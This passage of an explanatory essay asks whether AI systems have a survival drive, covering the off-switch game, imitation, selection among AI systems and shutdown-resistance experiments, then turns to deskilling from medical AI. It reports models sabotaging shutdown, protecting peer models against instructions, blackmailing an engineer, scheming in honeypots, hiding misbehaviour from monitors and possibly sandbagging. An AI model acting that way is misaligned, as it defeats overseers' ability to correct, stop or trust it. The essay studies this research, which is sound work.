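Russell and three colleagues asked whether a machine could have the same attitude. Their paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), describes a game between a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It moves first and can act at once without consulting the human, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch.

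Suppose the robot's planned action is equally likely to be worth +8 or −6 to the human. Acting at once is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × (−6) = 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human knows which case is real, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 0 = 4 on average. The robot does best by leaving its off switch working, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

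Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the benefit of waiting as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

Here U is the value of the action to the human, π(U) is the probability that she allows it, and E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. In the example, Δ is 4 − 1 = 3. If the human always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If the robot is certain which it will be, it gains nothing by waiting.

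The result depends on the human judging well. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting in this example is worth 4 − 7e, and the robot does better to act at once when e exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the more reliable the human must be for waiting to be the better choice. If the robot is 90% sure, acting at once is worth 6.6 and waiting is worth 7.2 − 7.8e, so the robot will wait only if e is below 1/13, or about 8%.

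A robot would sometimes be right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. But a machine that overestimates its own judgement would not let a competent adult switch it off either.

For the case where the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

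Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with π′, which measures how strongly the human's decisions respond to the action's real value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the interruptions were random. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

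Designers shouldn't just make the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that is less certain than its evidence justifies makes worse choices and so is less useful. This loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The game also assumes that the robot can learn the human's preferences only from her decision. If it had another way to learn them, it might disable the switch, find out what she wanted and then decide for itself.

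The game's most important assumption is that the robot is trying to do what is best for the human. The game shows that a machine can pursue goals and still have a reason to accept shutdown, so goal-directed machines don't necessarily resist it. It doesn't show that training gives a language model this kind of goal, or the right amount of doubt about it.

### Imitation of human writing

Language models learn from the writing of people who want to stay alive and from stories about machines that want the same. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for example, the computer HAL kills most of the crew and then pleads with the survivor who is disconnecting it. When a character learns that someone plans to destroy it, the story usually describes how it tries to save itself. A model that is good at continuing text may therefore produce self-protective words, and if the model is running as an agent, some of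 those words are commands that a computer carries out.

Imitation can produce effective behaviour without a motive. In one test of OpenAI's GPT-4, researchers gave the model a false name, Mary Brown, and told it to hire a human worker to help it past a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 falsely said it had a visual impairment. Quanta Magazine points out that the internet is full of accounts of how hard captchas are for people with poor sight, so this was a likely answer from someone called Mary Brown.

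The main objection is that imitation leads the model to play a role without giving it a drive to survive. Boudry argues that a model will continue a story of office intrigue as a schemer would, and would profess love just as readily in a romance. Mitchell notes that nobody worries about Sora, which generates videos, trying to avoid shutdown. She thinks chatbots prompt that worry only because they use language so well. Self-protective behaviour that appears in one scene and vanishes in the next isn't a lasting tendency, so it isn't a survival drive. Much of the argument over shutdown experiments is about whether they show anything more than this kind of role-play.

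Both critics think role-play can do harm. Mitchell warns that systems with access to someone's bank account could have "catastrophic effects" even if they were only playing a part, and Boudry would not give today's agents unrestricted access to email. An agent that handles a company's email could come across a real message about its own replacement, outside any experiment. Whether imitation amounts to a survival drive then depends on how often such situations arise in ordinary work.

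Imitation can also work against self-preservation, since people write about retiring gracefully and sacrificing themselves for others, and developers later reward a model for playing a helpful assistant. Self-protective behaviour that comes mainly from imitation should change with the wording and mood of the situation, while behaviour that comes mainly from instrumental reasoning should change with the chance of shutdown and what the model would have to give up to avoid it.

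### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection applies to AI. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argues that AI meets these conditions because systems differ from one another, companies keep and copy the successful ones, and new systems inherit features from old ones. He expects competition to push corporations and governments toward the most effective agents, which he thinks will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

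*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's paper, uses "selfish" broadly, for any trait that expands AI's influence at people's expense. An AI system that helps engineers build a more intelligent but less understandable successor counts as selfish, whatever its motives.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows, because the conditions don't specify who does the selecting. In their view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Dogs meet all three conditions, yet breeders made many of them gentle and obedient, often by killing the aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing. Similarly, people decide which AI systems to develop, release and retire; GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself in the wild. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026)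 also argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, to the point of slavishly pleasing its users.

Boudry and Friederich don't think market competition changes this. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers want safe flights, regulators demand them and a serious security failure can help bankrupt an airline. They caution that a domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

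The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels find the comparison with dogs too comforting. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control. They think even breeding could go wrong. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that farmers selected animals for traits that did not affect human control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which may erode that control. Müller and colleagues' *Reply to Boudry* (2026) adds that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

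In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that for decades people have selected chess computers for greater ability without making them any harder to control. He also points out that dog breeders knew nothing about genes and had to judge by outward behaviour too.

But breeders who select on behaviour may not get the trait they want. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites research in which developers penalised AI models for misbehaviour in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. Boudry and Friederich argue that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness arises. That argument doesn't fit this case, because the training only had to favour hidden misbehaviour over visible misbehaviour, and no selfish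 motive had to come first.

Both sides agree that AI systems that copy themselves would be an exception to domestication. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", like farm animals that escape and breed on their own. If the copies varied and passed on their differences, the ones best at avoiding deletion would leave the most descendants. Imperfect attempts to wipe them out would favour the copies that are hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. After enough generations, the survivors would have a survival drive, even if no copy had ever reasoned about shutdown.

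They disagree about how close this is. Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already replicated without explicit prompting and made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but say the abilities make uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than the end of the world. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

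Lo and Zhao study the range between domestication and ferality. They start from Samuel Butler's 1863 suggestion that machines might treat people kindly because the machines depend on them. Their mathematical model tests when natural selection would favor this kindness. In the model, an AI system can spend some of its resources on helping people or put everything into replicating itself. Helping slows its growth. But systems of the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can hit them all, and people may choose to restore the systems that have helped them.

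Helping can win in the long run, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a shared failure occurs in one period out of four. A lineage that puts everything into replication doubles in each good period and shrinks to a tenth of its size in the bad one, so over four periods it is multiplied by 2 × 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. A helpful lineage grows by only 60% in each good period but keeps 80% of its size in the bad one because people restore it. Over the same four periods, it is multiplied by 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 × 0.8, or about 3.3.

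Selection stops favouring helpful systems if people are too bad at identifying them, or if the systems become good enough at restoring themselves. People may also stop evaluating AI systems, because the work takes effort and everyone shares the benefits, including those who don't do it. These results come from a model, not from observations, but they point to a weakness in the comparison with domestication. Dogs have stayed tame because people kept control of their breeding, and someone has to keep similar control over which AI systems are selected.

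Selection by people can also make a product persist without giving it a drive to survive. Boudry accepts that companies may breed AI systems to hold users' attention, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. Cigarettes persist partly because smokers find them hard to give up.

### What a toaster lacks

Toasters did not evolve in the wild, don't maintain their own bodies, don't reason about goals and haven't learned from human writing, but they have gone through a kind of selection. Boudry and Friederich point out that consumer products vary, descend from earlier designs, and spread or disappear according to what people buy. Toaster makers have competed for about a century without producing a toaster that resists being unplugged, which fits the domestication argument fairly well.

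Andreessen's comparison therefore holds for evolution and bodily self-maintenance, which AI agents also lack, but not for reasoning and imitation, because an AI agent can make plans and has learned from human writing.

| Possible source | What it predicts for AI | Does a toaster have it? | Does an AI agent have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution in the wild | No inherited survival instinct | No | No |
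| A self-maintaining body | No concern for its own existence unless someone builds a machine with a precarious body | No | No |
| Instrumental reasoning | Resistance when shutdown is likely and cheap to avoid, unless its goals favour accepting shutdown | No | Possibly |
| Imitation of human text | Self-protective behaviour that depends on how a situation is described | No | Yes |
| Selection among systems | Mostly the traits people select for while they control copying; systems that are hard to delete if they lose control | Only selection by makers and buyers | Mostly selection by developers and users so far |

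## How AI models behave when told they will be shut down

If a model protects itself because of instrumental reasoning, it should resist when a shutdown threatens its task, but if it is imitating stories about frightened machines, it should resist when its situation resembles one of them. Researchers have tested this by giving models a task, letting them learn that someone is about to shut down either them or another model, and counting how often they interfere.

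### Shutdown before the task is finished

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. They gave each model a simple task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Several models, including xAI's Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the mechanism so they could complete the task.

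Schlatter and colleagues tested whether models interfered with shutdown because they didn't realise they were supposed to allow it. Even when explicitly told not to interfere, some models did so in up to 97% of trials (95% confidence interval 96–98%). The models differed substantially, and 97% was not a typical rate, but the result shows that a plain instruction does not make every model easy to switch off.

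The strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown also affected the results. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user prompt. The system prompt is text that a developer puts ahead of the conversation to set the model's general rules, and the user prompt contains the request itself. Developers usually want the system prompt to take priority, so the instruction ought to have worked better there.

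If a survival drive caused the resistance, there would be no obvious reason for it to depend on where the instruction to allow shutdown appeared. The placement might matter if the model instead has a strong tendency to do what the user asks. The model may treat the instruction as part of the task when the two arrive together, but when they arrive separately, they may conflict. This is only a guess, but it would explain an otherwise very odd result.

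This experiment supports instrumental reasoning more than the other possible sources of a survival drive. A system whose only goal is to finish its task would resist a near-certain shutdown almost every time, while one that also has the goal of obeying would resist less once told not to interfere. The differences between models may therefore reflect how heavily each developer's training rewarded finishing tasks relative to obeying instructions. A simpler explanation is that training gave some models a habit of working around obstacles, and they did the same with the shutdown without reasoning about survival. Imitation of fiction explains less here because a simple task offers little drama to imitate.

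The three models that Schlatter and colleagues name all date from 2025, and OpenAI and Google have both released newer generations since.

### Keeping another model running

Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, led a study of whether models would protect each other. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* covers eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the Flash and Pro versions of Google's Gemini 3, the Opus and Haiku versions of Claude 4.5, and three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7). All eight sometimes acted against their instructions in order to keep another model running, at rates of up to 99%.

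*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment in which Song's team invented an AI company called OpenBrain. They gave one model, the "critic agent", the job of evaluating a second model's work or managing the server files that contained it. If the critic did its job faithfully, the company would shut the second model down. No prompt asked the critic to prevent this. Documents it came across while working described its past dealings with the other model.

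The team varied how the peer had treated the model in the past. Models protected cooperative peers more often than unhelpful or hostile ones, but they gave even the unhelpful and hostile peers some protection. Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the peer's shutdown in 99.7% of trials where the two had worked well together.

In another comparison, Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in an average of 31% of trials when a peer was present, but in only 1% when it was alone. If the model had a strong, constant attachment to its own operation, it should have interfered often when alone too. Gemini 3 Flash's written reasoning offers a clue to why the peer's presence mattered, since it included the thought that the peer would "lose its partner" if Flash were shut down.

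Instrumental reasoning is a poor explanation for most of this. The critic's task was to assess or manage the other model, and protecting that model meant doing the task badly. Imitation fits better, because human writing is full of people who stand by their colleagues. The models may also have learned from safety training to avoid causing harm, and applied that to software. Song's team considered both explanations, along with role-play and a genuine motive to preserve the other model. In comments that Fortune (2026) quotes, the researchers suggest "something resembling AI solidarity", but Song told Kahn that they did not know which explanation was right.

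The published comparisons give little reason to think that models protect AI peers out of solidarity, which would be alarming, rather than a general reluctance to harm. Researchers could test this by replacing the AI peer with a human employee who faces dismissal. If models protect the human just as often, they are not siding with AI. Song's team had not yet tried this when Kahn's article appeared in April 2026.

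The two Claude models sometimes objected openly. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, called them "unethical" and argued that the peer deserved an appeals process. Kahn notes that Anthropic, which makes Claude, trains it on a written constitution in which the company promises to try to preserve the weights of retired models. The constitution contains no instruction for Claude to protect itself or its peers, but Claude may have learned from it that deleting a model is a serious matter. A supervisor can at least see an open refusal, whereas some of the other models protected the peer only when they thought nobody was monitoring them.

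A smaller body of evidence comes from Thilo Hagendorff's team in Stuttgart. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) reports that 38% of agents sabotaged their own shutdown. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026) gives 38.3% but describes agents that had to oversee another system and tried to stop its shutdown. If AOinform is right, the result belongs with Song's. One agent reportedly compared switching off its partner to murder if this destroyed the partner's memory or identity. This again looks more like moral language learned from people than a calculation about finishing a job.

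### How much of the behaviour comes from the prompt

Researchers at Google DeepMind have produced the best evidence that such experiments do not show a survival drive. In March 2026, Kahn reports, they found that earlier cases of blackmail and secret resistance to shutdown stemmed largely from prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. When they left that language out, the risk that a model would scheme or sabotage to preserve itself fell to almost nothing. They also found that businesses almost never write such prompts.

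The 1% rate for Gemini 3 Pro without a peer fits this finding well, but the higher rates in the peer experiments do not. Song told Kahn that her prompts did not stress the importance of the task either. So strong wording about goals can produce resistance, but it can't be the only cause. Song's scenarios were artificial in a different way, because honest work always led to another model's shutdown.

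A later Google DeepMind study, *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026), used a more natural setting. It gave Gemini models coding tasks in the company's own alignment research code. Each task was a honeypot, a tempting opportunity to misbehave, in this case by pursuing instrumental goals. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when a prompt encouraged them to be goal-directed or aware of their situation, or gave them a hidden goal. They seldom suspected a test, which makes their good behaviour more convincing. Google has an interest in finding that its models behave well, but it published the conditions under which they behaved badly.

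Public accounts of these experiments often omit the test conditions. In July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton told an audience at the Royal Institution in London about a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and acted to avoid it. He concluded that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine traced the story to a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI, and read the transcripts. The researchers had told the model that its goal was to advance renewable energy, that it must achieve this goal "at all cost", and that "nothing else matters". The model then learned from a company email that its replacement would abandon renewable energy. The email also described a way to avoid being replaced.

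Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, the testing report published with the model. Apollo Research tested an early version of that model too, so he may have had a different experiment in mind. But the magazine is right that his audience needed to hear about the prompt. Apollo disclosed it in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, where it labels one of its settings "Strong Goal Nudge" and concedes that it is hard to draw clear real-world recommendations from the results.

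Quanta Magazine goes too far in concluding that the model cared about being shut down only because a human told it to. The human told it to care about renewable energy, and the model still had to connect that goal with its own replacement, even if the email made the connection very easy to see. Omohundro predicted this kind of inference for his chess robot. The test therefore supports the claim that a model with an overriding goal may treat continuing to run as a means to that goal, but it provides almost no evidence about models without such a goal.

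### Blackmail and role-play

Anthropic's best-known test, from May 2025, placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company. The model read emails showing that the company would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs it threatened to reveal the affair, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic reported that the model "generally prefers advancing its self-preservation via ethical means", but the designers had left it only two options, to accept replacement or attempt blackmail. Anthropic cautioned that such behaviour appeared "only in exceptional circumstances", as quoted in Quartz.

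People have drawn opposite lessons from the blackmail. LawAI, which publishes commentary on law and AI, treats it as perhaps the clearest sign that capable systems will by default use whatever strategies might succeed, including criminal ones. Boudry thinks the model was role-playing, continuing the office thriller that the emails set up.

Boudry applied this reading to the shutdown experiments in a reply on Human Progress, though he admitted that he had not yet read all of Schlatter and colleagues' paper. He pointed out that models which resist shutdown in one set-up comply in another, depending on wording and framing. He thinks this indicates "brittle, local policy-following" rather than an overarching goal of staying alive.

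He is right that the behaviour is unstable, and the odd effect of the system prompt is good evidence for his view. But an agent whose only goal was to finish its task would also behave differently when the task or its instructions changed, so instability doesn't establish role-play in particular. Role-play explains the blackmail, with its ready-made plot, better than it explains a model continuing a simple task after being told to allow the shutdown.

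One comparison might seem to refute the role-play reading. According to Anthropic's figures, cited in La Salle Falconer (2025), Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55% of the time when its output described the scenario as real, and 6.5% of the time when its output described it as a test. If the model had only been playing along with a story, it should have blackmailed more often when it had identified the scenario as a test, because nobody would get hurt.

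Boudry could answer that a model which says it is in a test is now playing a well-behaved assistant rather than a character in the story. The comparison also isn't a proper experiment, because the runs were grouped by the model's own judgment, and those in which it suspected a test may have differed in other ways. Still, the model blackmailed more often when it took the victim to be real, which makes it hard to dismiss the blackmail as harmless fiction.

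The model's stated reasons do not establish that it acted to preserve itself, because a language model can write about self-preservation whether or not that motive guided its actions. PC Gamer quotes some of these reasons from Anthropic's research, including "Self-preservation is critical" and an invented rule that "my ethical framework permits self-preservation when aligned with company interests". Anthropic's researchers thought that a desire for self-preservation might have contributed, but so might a belief that the company needed the model or suspicion about the scenario.

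Whether a model has a motive of its own or is playing a role matters less to an operator than to a philosopher, because a threatening email gets sent either way. Mitchell, who doubts that chatbots want to survive, made the same point about systems with access to a bank account. Song's team also ran some of their scenarios, with an invented company and files, in real software that companies use to build working agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently acted to save the other model. Businesses now have some AI agents supervise others, so a model playing a loyal colleague could make that supervision unreliable even if it has no motive of its own.

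Whether the behaviour is role-play affects how to prevent it. If a particular kind of story triggers it, developers can train models on such stories and operators can avoid prompts that resemble them. Those measures would be much less effective against a model that reasoned on its own, whatever the situation, that it had to keep running.

### The models of late 2026

Developers have since replaced every named model whose rate of shutdown resistance has been given so far. Claude Opus 4, for instance, is several generations behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Developers report encouraging figures for their recent models, but these mostly come from tests of other kinds of disobedience.

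Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the versions released in September, reports that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses monitored during the company's internal use, and that it did so to complete the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal. Even at that low rate, ten million responses would include up to a thousand such cases. The monitoring found no long-term strategic deception.

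Anthropic also had other Claude models test Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 simulated investigations and score its behaviour on several dozen measures, including unprompted self-preservation. The company considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, since few of the scenarios give any particular misbehaviour a chance to occur. It found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to bypass steps that required human approval, but probed the limits of its permissions slightly less. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model is "overeager" to solve tasks and does not seek control for its own sake. The shutdown trials suggested something similar about the models of 2025.

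Anthropic lists several blind spots in the audit, including very long tasks, impossible tasks and situations with several AI agents, where the peer experiments found their highest rates. The judge was an earlier Claude model, Mythos 5. Song's results cast a little doubt on that choice, although the judge was not told that a bad score would get the model it was scoring shut down.

A harder problem is that newer models are better at recognising tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators looked inside Mythos 5.2 and, in 43% of audit transcripts, found signs that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape what it did. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. As cheema reasonably complains, Anthropic gives little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

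A small experiment suggests that knowing it is being tested could change a model's behaviour a lot. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, in tests that offered an opportunity to cheat, adding one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and concerned cheating, not shutdown. But if a model resists shutdown less when it recognises a test, as Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less, then a low score from a model that often recognises tests is weak evidence that it would accept shutdown outside them.

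OpenAI's results raise similar doubts. After its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, the company built a test of a closely related kind of disobedience, whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. But OpenAI also acknowledges in Astra's system card that the newer model is harder to monitor. If Astra deliberately underperformed in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it", the company wrote in a passage that Transformer quotes.

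### Whether "no survival drive" still describes the behaviour

The experiments are fairly weak evidence against Andreessen's claim that AI has no survival drive, but much stronger evidence against the further step in the toaster argument, that a machine without such a drive will not resist when people switch it off.

A survival drive is a standing tendency, so it should show up in most situations where a model faces shutdown. Animals' drives also depend on circumstances, since a rabbit runs only when it notices a fox. But Gemini 3 Pro knew it faced shutdown and, with no peer present, did not resist in 99% of cases. Resistance that appears mainly when a model has an unfinished task, a peer to protect or a prompt that puts one goal above everything else does not look like a standing tendency. "No survival drive" is still a fair description of most of what the models in these studies did.

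In experiments, some AI models resisted being shut down, in certain conditions nearly every time. These models had not evolved in the wild and had no bodies to maintain, so resistance requires neither. An instruction to finish a job, or a learned sense of loyalty, was apparently enough. An operator therefore cannot assume that a model will always stop when told, even if it has no wish to live.

The evidence for a survival drive would be much stronger if a model resisted shutdown after finishing its work, when it had no peer to protect and no goal to defend, and did not suspect a test. Resisting would then protect only the model's own operation.

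## How using a tool turns into depending on it

Some drivers would struggle to get home without satellite navigation, although the device does nothing to stop them from switching it off. Their dependence developed gradually and doesn't come from any motive in the device.

### Use, reliance and dependence

Suppose a delivery driver reaches 80 of every 100 addresses on time with a paper map, and 95 with satellite navigation. She uses the device when she turns it on because it helps. She relies on it once she arranges her work around it, perhaps by accepting a tighter schedule and leaving the map at home. If the device breaks, she has a bad day, but she can go back to the map and reach 80 addresses on time. She depends on the device once she can no longer return to 80 without it. After ten years of following spoken directions, she has become bad at reading maps, or shops have stopped selling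 them, and without the device she reaches only 60 addresses on time.

A tool is useful when people do better with it than they did before they adopted it. They depend on it when losing it would leave them worse off than they were before they adopted it. During an outage, people notice the whole drop in how well they do, but that drop is weak evidence of dependence because it includes the benefit the tool was adding. Suppose a driver scored 80 before she adopted a tool and 95 with it. If she falls back to 80 when she loses it, she has lost only the tool's benefit. A fall to 60 would mean she has also lost some of the ability she had before.

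Choosing the right baseline for measuring dependence is harder when people's skills would have changed anyway. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) compares the decisions people make after losing an algorithm's help with those they would have made if they had never had it, and calls a negative difference "deskilling". For an experienced driver who loses satellite navigation, this baseline is nearly the same as her skill before she got it, but for a teenager who has only ever driven with it, the two differ. Without the device, the teenager reads maps no worse than she did before she got it, but worse than if she had learned to drive with an atlas. A country can lose a skill in this way without anyone forgetting it, because the people who have it retire and their replacements never learn it.

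### From a better tool to a required one

Drivers adopted satellite navigation because it was better. Those who stop planning their own routes get less practice, so the skill tends to fade. As fewer drivers buy maps, fewer shops stock them. Governments also retire alternatives, as the United States did in 2010 when it shut down Loran-C, a ground-based radio navigation system.

Meanwhile, people build other systems on the assumption that the satellites work. Delivery companies set schedules that drivers can meet only with satellite navigation. Many phone networks and power grids take the exact time from satellite signals, so even people who never drive depend on the satellites. Finally, standards and laws start to require the technology. Since 2018, the European Union has required new car models to call the emergency services automatically after a serious crash and send them the car's satellite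 position.

Not every tool goes through all these changes, and people can reverse some of them. Road atlases are still on sale, and the US Naval Academy, which dropped lessons in navigating by the stars in the 1990s, resumed them in 2015. The later changes are generally harder to undo. A driver can relearn map-reading in a few weeks, but she can't rebuild a network of radio transmitters or repeal a safety law on her own.

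### Dennett's obligatory options

In the 2019 essay in which he denied that AI systems were agents, Dennett also argued that "options become obligatory", because people give up a little in return for new powers and soon "lose the ability to thrive without them".

His example comes from evolution. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but primates, whose diet was largely fruit, lost the ability. While fruit was plentiful, an animal born unable to make the vitamin did as well as its relatives, so the defect could spread. It became harmful when some of their descendants went where there was no fresh food, as sailors did on long voyages, and died of scurvy. A driver's sense of direction fades through disuse rather than mutation, and she can relearn it. But in both cases the loss does almost no harm while a substitute is available, so there is little to stop it.

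Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, had already applied this reasoning to AI. He called the process insidious because each step "makes good local sense". He wrote that only a fool would now do large sums on paper, and that a navigation system is much better than its owner at keeping track of where she is. His most serious example is medical diagnosis. If a machine proves better at it than human experts, he thinks doctors will be morally obliged to use it, and a doctor who defies the machine "will be asking for a malpractice suit".

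A doctor can come to depend on a machine even if no law requires her to use it. If she follows its advice and is wrong, she can say that she used the best method available, but she has no such defence if she overrules it and is wrong. She therefore has a reason to follow it even when she has doubts.

Dennett moves a little too quickly from the machine being more reliable to the doctor never overruling it. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, overruling the machine improves the results if the doctor is right more than half the times she does it. She could be less accurate than the machine overall and still achieve this, provided she overrules it only when she has information it lacks, such as that the laboratory mixed up two samples. A sensible court could take that into account. But recognizing those cases takes skill, and a doctor who nearly always defers to the machine gets little practice at it.

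Optional tools also don't always become obligatory. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) describes her Stanford hospital unit's three-month trial of software that spots growths in the bowel. The software made no clear difference to how often doctors found growths, so the unit stopped using it. The American Gastroenterological Association has made no recommendation for or against such software because the evidence on long-term results is uncertain. Dennett was writing about machines that are provably better, which this software had not been shown to be.

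### How reasonable choices add up

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, observes that each act of delegation may be reasonable, "even efficient", but that repeated delegation erodes the skill. A medical student who lets the software read one scan loses almost nothing. She faces the same choice with the next scan, and the same reasoning leads her to delegate again.

Substitutes disappear through the combined choices of many people. Suppose 1,000 drivers in a town each buy a map every year, and a shop will stock maps as long as at least 300 of them do. Drivers switch to satellite navigation one by one, and when the 701st stops buying, the shop no longer stocks maps for anyone. None of the 701 decided that maps should disappear, and most might gladly have paid a little each year to keep them available as a backup, but one driver's purchase almost never determines whether the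 shop stocks them.

A result that nobody chose isn't necessarily bad. The town might have voted to give up its maps if anyone had asked, but the drivers' sensible individual choices aren't evidence that the vote would have passed.

### Whether AI erodes the skills of experienced doctors

The most discussed evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals track each doctor's adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen.

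Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI-assisted colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used the AI on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

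If the AI caused that fall, R was below B and the doctors had become dependent in the strict sense. But a before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI was the cause, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues also had no record of how long doctors spent looking, and doctors find less when they hurry. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, though advanced adenomas are rare, and doctors might well start to miss the less serious ones first.

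The adenoma detection rate with AI was 25.3% in the later period, lower than the same centres had achieved without it a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Lost skill doesn't explain this very well if the software works, but a change in patients or workload would. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that AI may have looked good in earlier randomised trials partly because using it had made doctors worse at working without it. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had already used AI. She cites a review of 44 such trials, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without.

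Doctors with an average of 28 years' experience are also unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off. Patients would suffer either way, but a lapse of attention should be much easier to reverse than a lost skill.

Later results are more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori (who also worked on the Polish study) and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The rate for less experienced doctors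 rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Once adjusted for differences between patients, that final rate was no better than their rate before AI. AI apparently helped the less experienced doctors while they used it but had no lasting effect.

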